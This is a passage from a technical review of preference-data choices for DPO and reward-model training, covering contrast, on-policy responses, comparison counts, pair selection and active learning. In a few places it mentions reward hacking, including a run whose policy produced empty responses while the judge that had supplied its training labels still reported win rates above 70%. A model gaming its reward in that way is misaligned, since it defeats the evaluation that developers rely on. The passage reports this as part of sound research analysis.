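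A large contrast does not guarantee a gain either. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026) tested datasets in which one model wrote all the winners and another wrote all the losers. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct averaged 40.2 on seven benchmarks before training on these pairs. Its average rose by only 0.2 points when Qwen3-32B wrote the winners and Qwen3-0.6B the losers, by 1.3 with OLMo 2 32B and 1B, and by 3.2 with an existing mixed preference dataset. A student trained to tell two particular models apart may learn as much about their habits as about quality.

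Poor results sometimes come from the training settings. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that routes each token through a few of its many subnetworks. It reports that DPO on pairs preferring Qwen3-32B responses over Qwen3-0.6B responses at first lowered the model's accuracy, though the same recipe did not harm an ordinary model. DPO became useful after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the subnetworks.

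### Reconciling winner quality with contrast

The choice of benchmark explains part of the difference between the conclusions of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* and those of Pan and colleagues. The starting model does not, because both used the same one. When Pan and colleagues improved the UltraFeedback winners from low to best, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 10.7 points, but accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K rose by only 1.1 points. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* averages over 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, training on its three weak datasets gave scores from 15.8 to 36.1, and the dataset with the weakest winners gave the lowest score.

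The range of contrasts probably also matters. The smallest average gap between chosen and rejected responses in Pan and colleagues' datasets was 1.34 reward points, which would imply 79% agreement among raters if the scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale. If widening the gap stops helping before it reaches that size, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* would predict their finding that a wider gap added little.

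The winners also differed in quality relative to the model being trained. Supervised fine-tuning on Pan and colleagues' best winners nearly tripled the win rate, so those responses were worth imitating. When the winners are no better than the model, nearly everything useful is in their contrast with the losing responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback responses from weaker models only. Supervised fine-tuning on those winners lowered the model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

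Pang and colleagues tested the effect of response quality without contrast, using 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose two responses had identical ratings. Training on highly rated pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 2.7% for Llama 3 8B and 4.2% for Mistral 7B, compared with 2.9% and 3.3% for pairs with low ratings. These differences are within the margin of error of about one point. All these results suggest that a dataset first needs some contrast, and that improving the preferred responses then helps most on open-ended chat. Held-out accuracy can reveal a severe lack of contrast because it will stay near 50%, but it also stays there when raters are divided.

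### Where the responses come from

Two losers of equal quality can have different effects if only one of them is something the policy would write. Pan and colleagues mixed losers sampled from the model into their UltraFeedback data:

| Share of on-policy data | Win rate, good winners | Win rate, poor winners |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| 10% | 39.4% | 27.7% |
| 20% | 39.2% | 27.4% |

With good winners, a 10% share added 4.9 points, more than any change in the loser's grade had, but it also lowered the TruthfulQA score from 58.6 to 56.7. The gain was much smaller with poor winners.

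Kim and colleagues changed the winners instead. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled 16 responses from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and used a Skywork reward model to choose the best of these and the original winner. After DPO on the new pairs, they repeated the process with the trained model. To compare two policies, they sampled eight responses from each and checked whose best response had the higher reward:

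| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One round of better winners, against DPO on the original pairs | 52.7% |
| Two rounds, against DPO on the original pairs | 58.6% |
| One round, against the control run | 52.4% |
| Two rounds, against the control run | 54.1% |

The control run updated the reference model between rounds but kept the original pairs. It did worse than the run with new responses, so the new responses helped beyond the effect of updating the reference model. After two rounds, the run with new responses beat ordinary DPO 58.6% of the time but beat the control only 54.1% of the time. If the log-odds add up, the control would beat ordinary DPO about 54.6% of the time, which would mean roughly half of the two-round gain came from further training with an updated reference model.

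The same reward model chose the winners and judged the results, which favours the policies trained on its choices. Kim and colleagues see no consistent sign of reward hacking on other benchmarks. But their second round lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 80.8% to 77.0%, and lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, from 76.2% to 68.6%. The new winners were also both better and closer to the policy's own writing, so the experiment changed two things at once.

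Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same sources as the training pairs cannot show whether the training responses are too unlike those of the current policy. Checking this requires labelled pairs of responses from the current policy, as it does for reward models.

### How often each comparison occurs

Suppose the responses are suitable and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. DPO can still learn the wrong preference if some comparisons are much more common than others. The three-response example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, mentioned earlier, shows how. Call the responses A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy's single parameter $\theta$ makes its probabilities proportional to

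$$e^{\theta},\quad e^{-\theta},\quad 1$$

for A, B and C. The reference model has $\theta = 0$. Raising $\theta$ favours A at B's expense, and C always stays between them. The policy can therefore rank the responses A, C, B or B, C, A, but never in the true order, B, A, C.

By the Bradley-Terry formula, 73% of raters prefer B to A, 73% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. At the start the policy predicts 50% for each. With beta at 1, the implicit-reward margins are $2\theta$ for A over B, $\theta$ for A over C and $-\theta$ for B over C. The pull of each comparison on $\theta$ is its count, times the rate at which $\theta$ changes the margin, times the error in the prediction:

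| Comparison | Pull of one comparison | 5, 50 and 5 comparisons | 10 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.46 | −2.3 | −4.6 |
| A and C | +0.23 | +11.6 | +2.3 |
| B and C | −0.38 | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| Total | | +7.3 | −6.1 |

With unequal counts, the many comparisons of A and C outweigh the rest. Training settles at $\theta = 0.40$, where A has a probability of 47%, C 32% and B 21%, which causes the drop in average reward described earlier. With equal counts, $\theta$ settles at −0.43, B rises to 48%, and the average reward increases from 1 to 1.17. The two weaker responses are still in the wrong order, with C at 31% and A at 21%. If the other two comparisons are equally common, $\theta$ becomes positive once A is compared with C about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs.

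Collecting more data in the same proportions would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact preference rates. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$ regardless of the counts, because lowering $\theta$ is the only way to raise the average reward.

The researchers' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to each training response's implicit reward, so the policy does not have to account for every comparison by itself. In the example, it reaches $\theta = -0.50$ with either set of counts. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with each method. The model trained with AuxDPO correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, compared with 27.1% for the one trained with DPO. These results do not show how much of the difference came from uneven counts.

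Real datasets can easily be uneven, as the repeated comments in SHP show. The wrong policy can then have the higher held-out accuracy on the same dataset. If the validation set in the example has the same 5, 50 and 5 proportions, the policy that favours A agrees with 64% of the labels and the one that favours B with 36%. On a validation set with equal numbers of each comparison, they agree with 37% and 63%.

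## How many comparisons are needed, and which ones

A developer who has suitable responses and a way to label them must still decide how many comparisons to collect and which pairs to compare. Papers on selecting pairs often describe one method as more data-efficient than another, but the term does not always have the same meaning.

### Labels, pairs and compute

Data efficiency can mean policy quality per label, per pair trained on, or per unit of compute, including the compute used to score candidate pairs. Suppose three developers start with the same 10,000 unlabelled pairs and end with equally good policies. The first labels 3,000 random pairs and trains on all of them. The second labels all 10,000, scores them with a model, and trains on the 1,000 that look most useful. The third scores all 10,000 before buying any labels, then labels and trains on 2,000. Training on a pair takes one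 second of GPU time, and scoring it takes half a second.

| Method | Labels bought | Pairs trained on | GPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Choice after labelling | 10,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Choice before labelling | 2,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |

Each method is the most efficient in one column, so which is cheapest overall depends on the price of a label. If a GPU second costs a tenth of a cent, choosing comparisons before labelling costs $4 more in compute than choosing them at random but saves 1,000 labels, so it is cheaper overall when a label costs more than 0.4 cents. Human labels cost far more than that, but labels from a small language model may cost less.

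### Clear preferences and connected comparisons

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that learning speed depends on how far apart the responses' true scores are and on how well the comparisons connect the responses. They assume that true scores exist and that the model can represent them. If $\Delta^*$ is the true score gap of a test pair, then with high probability the model's ranking accuracy is at least

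$$\sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\Delta^*|\ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C}{k^2\,\lambda}\right]$$

Here $D$ is a constant, $C$ is a term that shrinks as the number of training pairs grows, and $\lambda$ is the connectivity. The bound uses the fact that a model ranks a pair correctly if its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap. $C$ is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so if every gap is halved, the same guarantee needs 16 times as many pairs. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real learning may be much faster.

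Connectivity measures how much a scoring error on the test responses must show up in the training comparisons. Suppose a developer has six labels to spend on four responses, A to D. For a fixed list like this, connectivity is a standard property of the graph whose lines are the comparisons. The last column gives the variance of the estimated gap between A and D, in arbitrary units, when raters are close to evenly split:

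| Use of the six labels | Connectivity | Variance of the A–D gap |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D, three each | 0 | Unlimited |
| A–B, B–C and C–D, two each | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| All six pairs, one each | 4 | 0.5 |

Collecting more labels for the pairs in the top row would never show whether A is better than D. A language model is less limited because it can use similarities between responses, but it still has to learn from comparisons that are relevant to the test responses.

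In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, widening the smallest score gaps raised accuracy, mainly when there were few training pairs. Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing losing responses that increased connectivity helped only when the score gaps were already large.

They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using fixed text representations from Llama 3.1 8B, and tested all four on UltraFeedback pairs relabelled by a Skywork reward model:

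| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test set (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-oriented datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having the lowest connectivity, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because its test set came from the same source. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity, margin size and test set source.

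### Diminishing returns

Accuracy on new pairs can grow slowly as training data is added. For the control runs in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B on a random tenth of each dataset and on the full dataset. Using the full dataset instead of a tenth raised accuracy on RewardBench by 1.3 points for SHP, 1.7 for RLHFlow (a mixture of 100,000 pairs), 3.7 for UltraFeedback and 6.2 for an earlier Skywork dataset of 77,000 pairs.

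Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the gold reward grows when a policy is optimised against a reward model. In their theoretical model, responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward is at most

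$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many random draws improves slowly as their number rises. On average, the best of 100 draws is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it. The formula also implies that the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimising further than the data supports risks reward hacking.

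To test this, they trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then used each reward model for best-of-n sampling and measured the highest gold reward it reached. When labels were free of noise, growth with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this reward. By this fit, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 30,000 gives two thirds of the gain achieved by 300,000, and the last 150,000 comparisons give just under a tenth.

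The pattern persisted when simulated raters' random choices changed a third of the labels. The form of the curve is less certain, because plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well for the smallest model, and slightly better with noisy labels. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts, with 300 pairs each, and the largest covered 1,000 prompts, so the curve shows the value of more prompts as much as of more pairs. The experiments also used the gold reward to find the best n for each model, which a developer cannot do.

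Adding more preference pairs may not improve a reward model if the pairs are uncurated. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after curation by people and language models. In tests on an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on a reward model trained on a small seed set, but adding more curated pairs kept raising the average benchmark score. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven reward model benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

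A preliminary version outscored the previous best model after training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million. Training was therefore efficient per pair, but this doesn't show that it was efficient per label, because people and models had already curated the data. Curation also helped more when annotators had more support. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their curation raised the average score by 0.4 points over the seed model. When they also had written guidelines and could check responses with search engines and language models, it raised the score by 3.2 points.

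### What selection rules measure

Most selection rules sort pairs by a margin, but they use different margins, and a small value does not always mean the same thing:

| Margin | Needs a label or rating first? | Meaning of a small value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two responses' ratings | Yes | The responses are about equally good |
| Winner's implicit reward minus the loser's | Yes | The scoring model is unsure, or disagrees with the label if the value is negative |
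| Size of the implicit reward gap, ignoring its sign | No | The scoring model is unsure |

The reference model's log-ratio is another possible measure of difficulty, since it determines how hard a raw ranking is to correct. Any rule that needs a pair's label before selecting it can reduce the number of pairs trained on, but not the number of labels bought.

Clear-cut and close comparisons each have advantages. Clear-cut comparisons give more reliable labels. If 95% of raters prefer one response, a single label matches the majority's preference 95% of the time, compared with 55% when raters split 55 to 45. But DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

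In each of eight rounds, Liu and colleagues tested the current reward model on pairs that people had checked, then used its errors and confidence to decide how many similar pairs to retrieve from the unchecked pool. They retrieved eight for each pair the model ranked wrongly. For pairs it ranked correctly, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose, with four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. People had to label the checked pairs, but the search needed no new labels.

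### Selecting the smallest implicit reward gaps

Qi and colleagues select pairs that are hard for a model that has already been through preference training. They compute the implicit rewards of both responses using a Llama 3 policy and the version of it from before preference training, subtract the loser's reward from the winner's, and sort the pairs from the lowest gap to the highest. They keep the first 10% and train a different model on them. The table gives the RewardBench accuracy of reward models trained from Gemma 2 2B, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of DPO policies trained from Tülu-3-8B-SFT:

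| Dataset | Accuracy: random 10% | Accuracy: smallest gaps | Accuracy: all pairs | Win rate: random 10% | Win rate: smallest gaps | Win rate: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 68.8% | 70.6% | 70.1% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 71.9% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 70.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 73.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

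The selected tenth beat the random tenth on every dataset by both measures. Its leads in win rate are only about one point, smaller than the margin of error of about 2.8 points for a win rate near 20% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The evidence therefore comes from the consistency across datasets rather than from any single comparison. Choosing the longest pairs instead gave 73.0% accuracy on Skywork, so length explains at most part of the advantage.

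Qi and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They describe the selected pairs as boundary cases with gaps near zero, where DPO's updates are larger than on pairs with wide positive gaps. But they sort by the signed value, so negative gaps come first. If the scoring model ranks more than 10% of the pairs against their labels, it contradicts the label on every selected pair. Some of these labels will be right, which makes the pair useful, and others will be mistakes. *RLTHF*, discussed earlier, flipped labels that contradicted its reward model and also reported better results.

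The sweep over subset sizes on SHP supports this concern:

| Share of SHP kept | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 70.6% |
| 15% | 71.1% |
| 20% | 70.8% |
| 50% | 69.9% |
| 100% | 70.1% |

The lowest-gap 5% contains about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the Skywork subset that gave 75.9%, so size alone is unlikely to explain the poor result from the lowest-gap pairs. Many of the pairs with the most negative gaps may be mislabeled.

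On Skywork, scoring, selection and DPO training together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on all the pairs. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, training on the subset took about 13 minutes and scoring took most of the other 70. Training on a random tenth would also have taken about 13 minutes, with no scoring, and its win rate was only one point lower. The scores can be reused for other models without repeating the scoring, but the method needs every pair to be labeled in advance.

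### Should small-margin pairs be discarded?

Pang and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion about difficult pairs. They ran DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three ranges of rating difference, and wider differences produced better policies. Other researchers have discarded small-margin pairs because of results like this. Pang and colleagues argue instead that DPO is the wrong way to learn from these pairs, so their method, described earlier, uses supervised fine-tuning for them.

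The fine-tuning comes after DPO, which takes the other pairs in order from the largest rating difference to the smallest. The method is sensitive to where the second stage begins, as AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama 3 8B show:

| Pairs given to supervised fine-tuning | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| 7,387 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| 18,653 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
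| 30,653 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The best setting has a much higher length-controlled win rate than DPO, and also beats a method that discards difficult pairs, which scored 8.9%. But on Arena-Hard, another test judged by a language model, the same policy scored 16.6%, below ordinary DPO's 20.4%. When the researchers exchanged the hardest 10% of pairs for the next hardest 10%, to imitate errors in the ratings, the length-controlled win rate dropped to 8.7%. They present this as evidence of robustness, but the drop removes the whole advantage over DPO on that measure.

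These findings and those of Qi and colleagues can both hold, because the two groups measure difficulty differently. Two responses with nearly equal ratings offer little contrast, and their label is unreliable. A pair with a low implicit reward gap may contain an excellent response and a poor one that the scoring model ranks wrongly, and a model can learn a lot from such a pair if the label is right. The measures overlap, since Pang and colleagues found that pairs with smaller rating differences tended to have a higher DPO loss. A claim about whether hard pairs help or hurt therefore needs to specify both the measure of difficulty and the training method.

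### Active learning

Active learning chooses pairs before anyone labels them, so it can reduce the number of labels a developer buys. In a simple version, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt. The developer then scores the candidates by uncertainty, sends the most uncertain ones to a rater, trains on the labels and repeats.

Uncertainty can be measured for a prompt or for a pair of responses. Entropy measures how widely the policy's responses to a prompt vary, and is estimated as the average negative log-likelihood of responses sampled from the policy. Preference certainty measures how strongly the implicit reward favours one response in a pair. *CoAct* (2026) also describes a hybrid rule, which keeps the prompts with the highest entropy and then applies preference certainty to their response pairs.

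Selection rules with the same origin can favor opposite kinds of pairs. *CoAct* attributes preference certainty to Muldrew and colleagues (2024) and describes it as choosing the pairs the model is least certain about. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) follows the same earlier work but chooses pairs with the largest implicit reward gap. A large gap can be informative if the model is confidently wrong, because the label then causes a large update, but the label changes little if the model is right.

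Two of the selection rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also look for wide gaps, but in predicted quality. For each prompt, many language models write candidate responses, and a reward model estimates lower and upper bounds on each response's reward. The two rules use these bounds to find pairs that probably differ greatly in quality. The paper reports results as good as those from datasets built without active selection, with as little as a sixth of the labels. This agrees with the evidence that DPO benefits from good preferred responses and some contrast with the rejected ones, so the gain may come from better responses as well as from more informative labels.

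Older statistical designs choose comparisons that reduce overall uncertainty about a model's parameters, or uncertainty about its least certain prediction. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that these aims do not suit preference learning. One reason to agree is that ranking needs only the sign of each score gap, so extra labels are wasted on a pair whose order is already clear. Zhao and Jun prove a problem-dependent guarantee on the number of labels, and report that their algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic data.

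### Random choice in online DPO

Oh and colleagues tested whether active selection still helps when the policy generates new candidate responses throughout training. They used Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2B for most experiments and Qwen2.5 7B for the rest. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with online DPO for 625 steps on prompts from the harmlessness or helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF, or from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples per setting. Random and active selection used the same number of labels, and they averaged every result over three random seeds.

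The active rule took the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps. The judges were DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model; Beaver, a reward model for safety; a strong Skywork reward model; and three sizes of GPT-5. The same judge labelled the training pairs and measured the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model. The table shows how many percentage points active selection added to the win rate that random selection reached:

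| Prompts and judge | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | +1.2 | +0.3 | +21.0 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | +22.8 | −1.2 | +18.5 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | −4.4 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | −7.0 | −18.7 | −3.4 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | −4.6 | −1.3 | −11.3 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | −20.5 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | −36.8 | −11.2 | −15.2 |
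| UltraFeedback, Skywork | +7.5 | +18.9 | +3.0 |

For Qwen2.5 7B on UltraFeedback, active selection lowered the win rate relative to random selection by 5.7 points with GPT-5 as judge, 6.5 with GPT-5-mini and 4.3 with GPT-5-nano. Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. A 17-to-10 split could easily be due to chance, but several of the GPT-5 differences are much larger than the variation between seeds.

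Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks to check whether training had damaged the models. All five gains above seven points in the table come from settings where random selection lowered this benchmark accuracy by an average of 9 to 13 points. These changes varied widely between seeds. For Gemma 2B with the Beaver judge, the average change was −9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9, which is roughly what would result if one run lost 28 points and two lost nothing.

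Active selection avoided these collapses on the harmlessness prompts, and Oh and colleagues suggest that it may stabilise fragile models. Their UltraFeedback results count against this, because active selection also led to average losses of more than 9 points there for Llama with DeBERTa and for Qwen3 and Gemma with Skywork. Overall, it preserved benchmark accuracy better in 16 of the 27 comparisons.

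Active selection also took 181 seconds per round of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. At the GPU price in the earlier example, the difference is about 17 cents a round. That would be a small price if active selection reduced the number of human labels needed, but in these experiments it brought no reliable gain over random selection with the same number of labels.

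Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs teach a pretrained policy well because its own responses are already varied and relevant enough. Diminishing returns may be another reason. If the curve found by Aouad and colleagues roughly holds for policies too, a rule that made each label as useful as two would add little once the dataset is large, and three seeds might not be enough to detect the gain. The study by Oh and colleagues covers only one active rule and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it does not rule out gains from rules that seek variety or, like *ActiveUltraFeedback*, predicted differences in quality.

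### When accuracy and responses favour different subsets

In the Skywork results of Qi and colleagues, the ranking of the three training sets depended on the measure. Reward model accuracy was highest with all the pairs, followed by the pairs with the smallest gaps and then the random tenth. The win rate of a DPO policy was highest with the smallest-gap pairs, followed by the random tenth and then all the pairs. A developer who chose the data by reward model accuracy would therefore have picked the set that produced the policy with the lowest win rate. However, the two measures come from different models, so this is not a direct test of whether a policy's own accuracy predicts its win rate.

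A random tenth of the data may have beaten the full dataset on win rate by chance or because it involved less training, but not because of how its pairs were selected. One pass over ten times as many pairs makes ten times as many updates, which can move the policy further from the reference model. As the policy moves away, accuracy can keep rising after the win rate has peaked. A small subset may therefore look well chosen because training on it stopped earlier. A fair comparison should also tune the number of steps and beta for the full dataset.

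The validation pairs can also favour one selection rule. A random subset has the same mix of easy and hard pairs as a validation set from the same source, but a subset of hard pairs does not. Training on hard pairs might therefore lower accuracy on ordinary pairs without making the responses worse. Filtering close pairs out of the validation set can raise accuracy without improving the policy. If a policy ranks 90% of wide-gap pairs and 55% of close pairs correctly, its accuracy is 72.5% on an even mixture and 90% after the developer removes the close pairs.

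A win rate can mislead too if the judge that measures it also supplied the training labels. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs with Gemma 2B and the Beaver judge, responses averaged 206 characters at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty, while the win rate was above 70%. Reading a few responses, or scoring them with a judge that took no part in the training, would have exposed the failure.
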